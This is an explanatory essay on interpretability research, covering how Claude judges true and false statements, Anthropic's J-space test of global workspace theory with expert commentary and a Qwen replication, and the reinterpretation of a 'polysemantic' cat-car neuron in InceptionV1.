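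The technical work behind these reports appears to be *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Its method explains why an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text, takes information from one position and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence for this. Instead, some heads responded to a match between the object and the colour, and others to a mismatch.

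This supports the idea that the model can judge a statement without first retrieving the fact, and it explains why TechSpot wrote about different mechanisms for true and false statements. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the model's knowledge and its judgements of truth are unconnected, and another example from the same work suggests that they are connected. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered it 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature became active at 1945, and attention heads used it to select that option, B. When the researchers suppressed this feature at B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. The feature seemed to depend partly on features that represent 1945 as the year the war ended, which suggests that the model drew on what it knew to judge the answer.

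Having two mechanisms also doesn't mean that they will disagree, and researchers have to compare a model's answers to find out how often they do. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues asked models to produce answers and then, separately, to judge them. ChatGPT could correctly say that 7 + 8 is 15 and then mark "7 + 8 = 15" as false. GPT-4 was consistent 76 per cent of the time. Training a smaller model on its own consistent answers raised its consistency from 60 to 93 per cent. These models are now old, and the study didn't include a comparable test of people, but it suggests that the rate of such contradictions varies and that training can reduce it.

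It is not clear that people judge such statements by retrieving the fact and comparing it. In 1974, Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed that people verify statements such as "a robin is a bird" by first checking how well the two ideas fit together. A very good fit leads to a quick "true" and a very poor one to a quick "false", and only the cases in between need a more careful check. This is one of several competing theories, but it closely resembles having separate signals for match and mismatch. The expectation that Haiku failed to meet therefore describes a database at least as well as it describes a person.

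### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have also questioned whether people's beliefs form a single consistent whole. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis suggested that he had held all three beliefs without believing a contradiction, because his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent in itself, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

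Later philosophers applied this idea to how people retrieve what they know. In a standard example, a person can't think of an English word ending in "mt" but agrees immediately that "dreamt" is one. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), propose describing such a person by listing what information they have available for each task. The same information may be available for recognising a word but not for finding it. Claude's two mechanisms fit this description well, since producing "yellow" and approving "Bananas are yellow" are different tasks.

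Experiments suggest a similar division in people. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who know better. One of their statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People who could name the kilt when asked still rated such statements as truer if they had seen them before. They used their knowledge to answer the question, but it didn't fully control how they judged the statement.

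Aaron Norby objected in *Against Fragmentation* (2014) that talk of fragments only redescribes such behaviour figuratively. If a person answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, saying that a different fragment produced each answer adds little. The objection has less force against the finding about Claude, because Kamath and colleagues identified particular heads and features, and could test the role of the "correct answer" feature by changing it. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms in a language model than philosophers have of fragments in a person.

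So the existence of separate mechanisms is a poor reason to call Claude alien. It is an even poorer reason to deny that Claude knows what colour bananas are. Denying it on those grounds would be what some philosophers call mechanistic chauvinism, the refusal to count an ability as real because it works differently from ours. Batson's comparison with a book also goes too far, because the parts of a network influence one another in ways that pages don't. Training adjusts all the weights on the same text, and one part of the network can use what another has computed.

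People and language models still differ in what happens after a contradiction is noticed. When Lewis noticed that his three beliefs conflicted, he kept the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel and replaced the other two with the belief that both ran roughly northeast to southwest. A language model can also correct itself when a user points out a contradiction, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is processing. But an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Unless the system saves a note or the developer trains the model further, the next conversation begins with the same two mechanisms and the same chance that they will produce conflicting answers.

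## A language model tested against a theory of conscious thought

Theories of fragmented belief concern information that a person can use for some tasks but not others, whereas global workspace theory concerns information available for almost any task. It began as a theory of human consciousness, and in July 2026 Anthropic published a test of it on Claude. The experts who commented on the results agreed about most of the evidence but disagreed about whether it should have surprised anyone.

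### A shared store for conscious thoughts

According to the theory the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel without our noticing them. One recognises faces, another parses sentences and another keeps the body upright. A little of the information enters a shared store, the global workspace, which makes it available to all these processes at once. A person can then describe the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. In this theory, being conscious of something just means that information about it has entered the workspace.

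Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux worked out how neurons might do this. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe two signs of conscious access in the brain. The first is ignition, in which brain activity suddenly grows and spreads about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person notices. The response to an unnoticed stimulus soon dies away. A stimulus at the threshold produces ignition on some trials and a fading response on the rest, with little in between. The second sign is limited capacity, which would explain why people who are concentrating can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

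In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block called the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech "access consciousness". He distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. The experiments on Claude concern only access. Some workspace theorists think that explaining access leaves nothing further to explain, but many philosophers disagree. Workspace theory also has many rivals, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between them.

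### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that people can usually put a conscious thought into words. They therefore looked for activation patterns that influence what Claude might say if asked. Anthropic explains that this may differ from what Claude is saying at the time.

A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer. After the last layer, a fixed grid of weights, W, converts the list into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a slight change to the list at an earlier layer would alter the list at the last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. Mathematicians call a grid of such effects a Jacobian. The researchers averaged these grids over many positions in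 a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, position t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, position t), for t′ at or after t.

Here h is the list of numbers. The result is one grid for each layer, and the lens uses it to skip the layers in between:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

The "norm" step rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output is a ranking of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point.

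Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to mention something from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose slightly strengthening a pattern raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, and changes the score for "the" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates the pattern only with "spider". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the averaged grid as the sum of a component that all contexts share and the average of what varies between them. The lens works best when the shared component is stronger.

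An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly to the earlier layer. The two tools agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives intelligible results earlier in the network.

The lens assigns every token a direction in the space of possible activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of directions could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The same neurons also carry information outside the J-space, so it isn't a separate compartment in the network.

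### What Claude keeps in the J-space

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it showed only the rest of "crookedly". Claude wrote neither "nine" nor "seven".

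Claude could also bring a named topic, such as citrus fruits, into the J-space. The topic appeared less often when the researchers told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. But just mentioning a topic could have almost as much effect as telling Claude to focus on it, so some of this apparent control may only be priming. Priming doesn't explain the arithmetic well, because the instruction did not contain the answer.

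In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish. As the model processed a question about the passage, the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction in its J-space with the "French" one.

| Request | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
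| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish prose | Spanish prose |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it did) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed answers about the language on essentially every trial and left the last two tasks largely unaffected. Hugging Face's *J-Space* interprets this as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reports and flexible reasoning. A similar division appeared when Claude had to end lines at a consistent width. Changing the number of characters recorded in the J-space changed the count Claude gave when asked, but not where it broke the line.

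The J-space also held reasoning steps that Claude never wrote down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

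A successful edit doesn't prove that a network normally uses the edited direction, as the experiments with restricted autoencoders showed. Gurnee and colleagues partly answered this objection. They derived a pattern for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger part outside did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

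The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for tokens Claude was likely to produce next. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a text. When they did this over a wide range of layers, its score on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. It solved school mathematics problems much better if it could write out the steps, presumably because the written steps then held what the J-space otherwise would have.

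The division between automatic and flexible tasks was less clear than this suggests. Removing the directions also damaged translation, summaries and answers to trivia questions, even though Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere give one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing. They concede that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need it. But then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition, and no longer a prediction of the theory.

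Removing the J-space directions made Claude describe its "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language, but it also flattened Claude's descriptions of a person opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space therefore contributes to writing about feelings in general, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude was reporting feelings of its own.

### How much fits in the J-space

The J-space explains at most 10 per cent of the variation in Claude's activations, beyond what random directions would explain. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. After Claude read the single word "shark", for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The count of 25 therefore can't be compared directly with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory.

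Gurnee and colleagues tested capacity with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words Claude had already read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. Claude was evidently representing the category through its members rather than memorising the list. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

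Dehaene and Naccache suggest interpreting the contents as a single state of mind rather than dozens of separate thoughts. On that interpretation, Claude's capacity could be close to a person's. But a lens that shows only whole tokens will miss concepts without a one-token name, so the number of ideas may be higher.

### Differences from the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research, but they list several ways it differs from the human workspace. They helped develop the workspace theory and discussed the experiments with Anthropic while the work was in progress, so they are not entirely independent judges. Their interest in the theory makes their acknowledgment of these differences more credible.

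Ignition was the main gap in the first draft that Dehaene and Naccache saw. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This looks like ignition, but the switch occurred across the activations as a whole and was only somewhat faster in the J-space. It may therefore reveal more about how middle layers handle ambiguity than about a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing a model images of varying contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

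Another difference is that signals in the brain travel round loops, which can sustain a thought without new input. In a standard language model, information passes through the layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache think the model might partly make up for the lack of loops by carrying out successive steps in successive layers and by reading what it has already written. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same layers repeatedly. The lens did not give usable readings when aimed at the final state, as it is in an ordinary model. After the researchers changed the target, interventions along the lens directions altered the models' output in the predicted ways. Whatever the lens finds can therefore exist in a network with loops.

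Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self. Within a conversation, though, its attention can retrieve any earlier part of the text, whereas a person's memory of the last few moments fades quickly. Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain to have neurons specialised for the workspace, but they consider this irrelevant to whether a machine could have a workspace.

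These differences concern several of Marr's levels. The lack of dedicated neurons is a difference in implementation and wouldn't make Claude's procedure strange. Perfect access to earlier text might make it strange, because a system that can look back at any time has less need to keep things in mind. Gurnee and colleagues expect the contents of the J-space to change more abruptly than a person's thoughts do.

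### Whether the J-space is one thing

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally, doubt something more basic. Plunkett had also led the study in which language models reported their decision weights. Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims:

- Claude has some representations that it can report and reason with.
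- Those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network.
- The stream also coordinates specialised modules, as the workspace does in the original theory.

They consider the evidence for a set of accessible representations strong. They see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced. Different accessible representations might depend on separate mechanisms, with some useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The lens could still detect them all, because each makes some token more likely.

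Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility. They identified attention heads that copy J-space directions unusually strongly and accurately. Switching off the best 1 per cent of these heads reduced the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off randomly chosen heads had no such effect. Butlin and colleagues reply that the scores used to pick these heads are averages, so each head might serve only a fragment of the J-space.

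They also doubt the evidence because the lens selects directions that affect later words, so it should tend to find influential ones. Showing that these directions influence many parts of the network is therefore weaker evidence of a common broadcasting system than it seems. Nobody yet knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and finding out would help settle whether there is one stream or several.

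Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that Claude has modules. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace", but they note that the modular picture of the human brain is itself contested.

### Expected by one expert and not by others

Gurnee and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. Language models have no direct equivalent of the loops that sustain the human workspace, but a common format would help any network that has to pass intermediate results from one process to another. The researchers first found representations that Claude could put into words, then discovered, "rather surprisingly", that Claude also used them for reasoning and the other functions they tested.

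Butlin and colleagues say the results "were not what we or the Anthropic team expected". They argue that informed people who failed to foresee such a structure should be less confident about what training on text can't produce, and less quick to dismiss the possibility that a language model is conscious.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and had led the study of clock addition, started from a different place. He already suspected that models had such a store, which he calls a cognitive space or working memory, and therefore needed little evidence to be convinced. Nanda derives it roughly as follows:

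1. A model can solve (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out any steps. The natural method produces 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.
2. Later layers can use the 7 only if earlier layers pass it on, so it must be somewhere in the activations between them.
3. Earlier research suggests that networks tend to represent concepts as directions in those activations.
4. Many circuits produce or use the same concept. After "Michael Jordan", for example, a model recalls "basketball" before it knows whether it will need to name his sport. It is more efficient for all these circuits to share one direction than for each pair to have its own.

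The argument doesn't involve consciousness or the brain. It also gives some reason to expect the difference between automatic and flexible tasks, because a concept that only one circuit produces and only one other circuit uses doesn't need a shared direction. The character count that Claude uses to place line breaks could be such a concept.

As Nanda recognises, the first step of the argument is less secure than it looks. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might not identify France as a separate step. It could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris directly. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this shortcut. But a model could in principle use it, so success at two-step questions was not enough to deduce the store with certainty.

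Nanda's argument also doesn't explain why the vocabulary should help locate the store. He calls it surprising that effects on output words give access to it, and even more surprising that the simpler logit lens partly works. The model could have represented its intermediate concepts completely differently from its output. He offers two explanations after the fact. Later circuits may, among other uses, output a concept as a word, so the concept's direction should have some effect on that word. And if many circuits need to use the same direction for a concept, training may favor the one that already produces the word.

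Butlin and colleagues also say that nobody could easily have predicted what the lens directions would do. They therefore disagree with Nanda less than it seems. Nanda expected the store but not such a convenient way to access it, and Butlin and colleagues were surprised by a larger set of findings that included both.

An expert's surprise can depend heavily on which claim they are considering. None of the commentators gave numerical priors, but suppose someone had given a probability of 0.9 to the shared store and 0.3 to the idea that output words would reveal it. Suppose also that the evidence for each claim was 20 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. The first probability would rise to 0.99, a Bayesian surprise of 0.12 bits, and the second to 0.90, a surprise of 1.13 bits. The same person would be about nine times as surprised by the second claim.

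Nanda was also "pretty surprised" that instructions to think about something affected the J-space, especially that they worked better than instructions not to think about it. He has no good explanation for how this happens. The global workspace theory fits that result better than his own argument does, because in that theory, deliberate control is a normal feature of conscious thought.

All these statements came after the results. Nanda wrote his derivation after reading a draft of the paper, so hindsight bias may have made it seem more compelling. Still, he had already published on how models recall facts about athletes, which is some evidence of how he thought earlier. Butlin and colleagues' report of their surprise is less open to that bias. But they don't say what they had expected, and their evidence about Anthropic's expectations seems to come mainly from the paper.

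Nanda writes that the paper didn't change his views on consciousness much. If a shared store is to be expected because it is efficient, then finding one gives little reason to distrust one's other expectations. Butlin and colleagues' argument from surprise should therefore persuade only people who didn't expect one. They also argue that any important similarity to the human mind should make consciousness in a model somewhat more likely, and this applies whether or not anyone expected the similarity. Even so, they remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences.

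### The replication in Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000, and Gurnee and colleagues' tests suggest that 25 is enough.

| Experiment | Result in Claude | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model is about to name | New item reached the top five answers on 88% of trials | Weak effect in the same direction |
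| Think of something while copying text | Often visible in the lens | Moderate success |
| Find and swap concepts across languages | Worked | Worked |
| Swap an unspoken step | Worked, and took effect earlier than swapping the answer | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Swap a planned rhyme | Worked in the published example | Failed |
| Find the steps of a calculation | Appeared in the right order | Failed |

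Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims, but the table supports a more cautious verdict. The experiments he had found especially persuasive in Claude, on rhymes, unspoken steps and arithmetic, failed or gave ambiguous results in Qwen. He suggests that Qwen may be too weak or that his team may have made mistakes. For the unspoken steps, he thinks the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, which Qwen may relate by the shortcut described above. These explanations are reasonable, but someone with a low prior for a shared store would want to see the experiments succeed before accepting that Qwen has one.

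The team also saw something that Gurnee and colleagues had not reported. Qwen has single tokens for many Chinese phrases, and some meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared when a sentence was ambiguous. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the researchers pushed activations away from these phrases, it sometimes replied with the health benefits of eggs. The examples were few and hand-picked, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If it holds up, the J-space can contain a step the model is about to take as well as the concepts it is working on. The lens could show that step in Qwen only because a single token happened to express it.

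### Looking for a human mind in a network

Researchers who start from a theory of human minds could bias their search towards finding similarities between a language model and people, either by choosing a measure that guarantees similarity or by testing only for features that people have.

Gurnee and colleagues accept that some connection between the lens's readings and Claude's verbal reports was inevitable, because they built the lens from effects on output words. The lens's definition didn't guarantee the other functions in the same way. For example, a direction that makes Claude more likely to say "spider" didn't have to control how many legs Claude counts.

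The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the problem is more fundamental. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective that is summarised in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he objects that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace, keeping those that naturally accompany reportability. He calls the resulting theory trivial and unfalsifiable. He also points to their admission that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

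The charge that the paper dropped requirements is partly fair. The five properties it tested for were reportability, deliberate control, use in reasoning, use in many different tasks, and selectivity. It did not require separate modules or loops, which Claude would have failed to show. But the paper states this openly, and "unfalsifiable" is too strong for the experiments, which could have failed. The French swap could have changed the language of the continuation, or the part of a concept outside the J-space could have worked as well as the part inside.

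A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective raised what may be a better objection. Any network that chains steps efficiently should keep a small set of readable directions and reuse them, so calling these a workspace adds no predictions. Nanda's derivation largely supports this. A result that both the theory of consciousness and the argument from efficiency predict may be strong evidence that the store exists, but it can't favour either explanation by much. The commenter thought only ignition would distinguish the two, and the evidence for ignition is still incomplete.

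Gurnee and colleagues also relate their results to rival theories. Recurrent processing theory, for example, holds that consciousness requires loops, which seems to rule out consciousness in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of processing steps may matter instead, and a deep network could provide those without loops. They may be right, but a finding that can fit so many theories is poor evidence for choosing between them.

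The theory led to experiments that an engineer might not have thought of. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which people have to avoid an obvious response. Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name a country other than the one implied. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier part of the J-space made Claude fail about five times as often, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked. Efficiency alone gives no obvious reason to expect suppressing a word to depend on an earlier stage than saying it.

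In the grid-cell dispute, researchers had designed part of the training target with the desired result in mind. Nobody trained Claude to have a workspace, so the structure that Gurnee and colleagues found can't have come from the theory. But the theory did affect where they looked and what they called the results. For example, they label the layers before the workspace "sensory" and those after it "motor", although Claude's early layers receive tokens and its last ones produce them.

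A search of this kind is more likely to miss a difference than to find a false likeness, because researchers have no reason to test for anything without a human counterpart. At least nine-tenths of the variation in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that much of it concerns low-level matters such as syntax, but the lens can't read concepts that no single token expresses. In an informal follow-up on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Viswanath split concepts into the parts inside and outside the J-space and injected each part separately. The model denied noticing the outside part, even though that part affected its behavior.

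## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

When researchers can't find a sensible concept in part of a network, the network may be organised differently from a human mind, or the researchers may have missed the concept. People have given both explanations for a neuron in a vision network that responded to cats and to cars. For six years it was a standard example of how oddly networks organise information. Then one of the researchers who had made it famous decided that they had misread it.

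### The cat-car neuron

InceptionV1 is a network that Google trained in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied it one neuron at a time. The researchers collected the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly and generated images by adjusting the input until the neuron was as active as possible. Many neurons had a clear role. Some detected curves, each at its own angle, and one detected dogs' heads from any direction. Another group responded to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. This puzzled the researchers until they saw that such a response helps the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

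The neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues ruled out "some subtle shared feature". They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits harder to trace, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each may link 25 different pairs of meanings.

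Neuron 4e:55 seemed strange mainly because so many of its neighbours each responded to one kind of thing. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess and were surprised by how much order they found. Someone who still expected a mess would have had no reason to be surprised by 4e:55. One participant in a discussion headed *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argued that people could and did predict neurons with several roles without looking at any model, because one role per neuron would be a very specific arrangement. Even the researchers who hoped for that arrangement didn't claim to have grounds for expecting it. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes *Toy Models of Superposition*, an influential Anthropic paper that says only that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron matched one feature, such as a dog's snout.

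### Five concepts in two neurons

Polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues suggested that they come from superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over several neurons so that it can hold more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it.

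Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the packing with five concepts in two neurons. The table adapts this example to allow negative activations. Each concept has its own pair of activations, and the five pairs are evenly spaced around a circle. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's current activation by the concept's value for that neuron and adds the two products. It detects the concept if the sum is above 0.5.

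| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score when only a cat is present | Score when a cat and a spoon are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Spoon | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Cloud | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Violin | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When the picture contains only a cat, the network detects only a cat. When it contains a cat and a spoon, the activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, and the network detects a car that isn't there. Five of the ten possible pairs cause a false detection like this.

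How much the errors matter depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each concept appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, only about one picture in a thousand contains two or more of the five. If each appears in 30 per cent, nearly half of all pictures do. Superposition therefore works well for rare concepts and badly for common ones. It also explains why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Neuron A is active for cats, cars and violins because the network has fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so some concepts share a neuron.

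On this account, 4e:55 responds to cats and cars because few photographs show both, so responding to both does little harm to the network's performance. The idea was influential, and researchers designed sparse autoencoders largely to separate concepts that share neurons in this way.

### The V shape

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, rejected this account in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and for the first time spending a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He saw a V, because a cat's face narrows towards the chin and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle.

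The neuron's responses to other objects fit this reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate it, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

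Researchers had looked for a shared feature before. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* considers whether such a neuron might represent sleekness, in which case snakes and ferrets should activate it too. It reports that in experiments of this kind, only cats and cars did. The responses to flames and pool tables contradict this, at least if weaker responses count. Ruling out sleekness also couldn't rule out other candidates, such as a V shape, which isn't especially sleek.

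Still, the neuron can't just be a V detector. The images that activated it most had eyes, whiskers and shiny bodywork, which aren't needed to detect angles, and any single explanation must also account for cat legs. Cammarata seems to accept some of this. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature underlying both. This claim is more plausible than the more dramatic one that spread online.

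Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity arises through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one concept and comes to detect related ones as training continues. In his example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Recursive generalisation is nearly the opposite of superposition, which puts unrelated things together. Cammarata says he helped to propose both explanations and, like most of the field, bet on superposition.

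He also lists more ordinary causes, such as poor tools and badly trained networks, and concludes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made much the same point with an imaginary detector of entropy, a physical measure of disorder. An observer who had never heard of entropy would call the detector polysemantic, because it would respond both when a gas warmed up and when two separate gases mixed.

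### How many neurons have one main job

One neuron can't support a claim about networks in general, so Cammarata also audited language models. The results look far better than those of his earlier work. In 2023, his project at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

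| Model | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half of the variation in activity | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% of neuron poles |

People often reported a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, but thezvi points out that the two figures aren't comparable. They come from different models and, more importantly, use different definitions of success. Suppose a neuron activates at 5 on the 1 per cent of words that fit its main meaning, and varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 on all other words. Nearly every activation above 4 comes from the main meaning, so an auditor looking at strong activations would conclude that the neuron has one meaning. But the main meaning accounts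 for only 20 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity, so it would have failed the 2023 test.

The Qwen figure also counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron in such a model can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two poles may have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

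He calls the audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the whole account as a working hypothesis, separates his observations from his speculations, and promises a technical paper on the language models.

Reactions to the essay divided roughly by profession. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while many interpretability researchers thought it was fine. Neel Nanda called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that knowing what a neuron mostly does is enough for safety. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with one for socks,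 and a label based on its usual function would not reveal this.

### Whether a common thread always turns up

If "a single meaning" is defined loosely enough, a determined observer can find one for any set of images. Suppose there are 300 simple visual properties an observer might think of, such as "pointed", "shiny" or "symmetrical", and each applies to a fifth of all kinds of object. If the properties are independent, two unrelated kinds of object will share about 12 of them by chance. Three kinds, such as cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, will share at least one about 91 per cent of the time. So an observer would probably have found a shared property for 4e:55 even if the network had combined its meanings at random. Hindsight bias then makes that property seem obvious to people who hear about it.

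A proposed common thread gains support when it predicts the neuron's responses to new images. The V shape has done this to some extent, and the strongest support is that rounded shapes have the opposite effect on the neuron. A vague description that merely covered cats and cars would have given no reason to expect that. How much the flames and pool tables add depends on how Cammarata chose them. They are successful predictions if he thought of pointed objects first and then tested them. If he found them among the images that already activated the neuron, he had more chances to fit the description to the data.

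In a stricter test, one person would see half of the images that activate a neuron and describe what they share. A second person, knowing only the description, would choose new images that fit it and others that don't. The researchers would repeat this with fake neurons, made by mixing images from several real ones, as a baseline. If descriptions of fake neurons predicted the unseen images as well as descriptions of real ones did, the shared features people described would be worthless as evidence.

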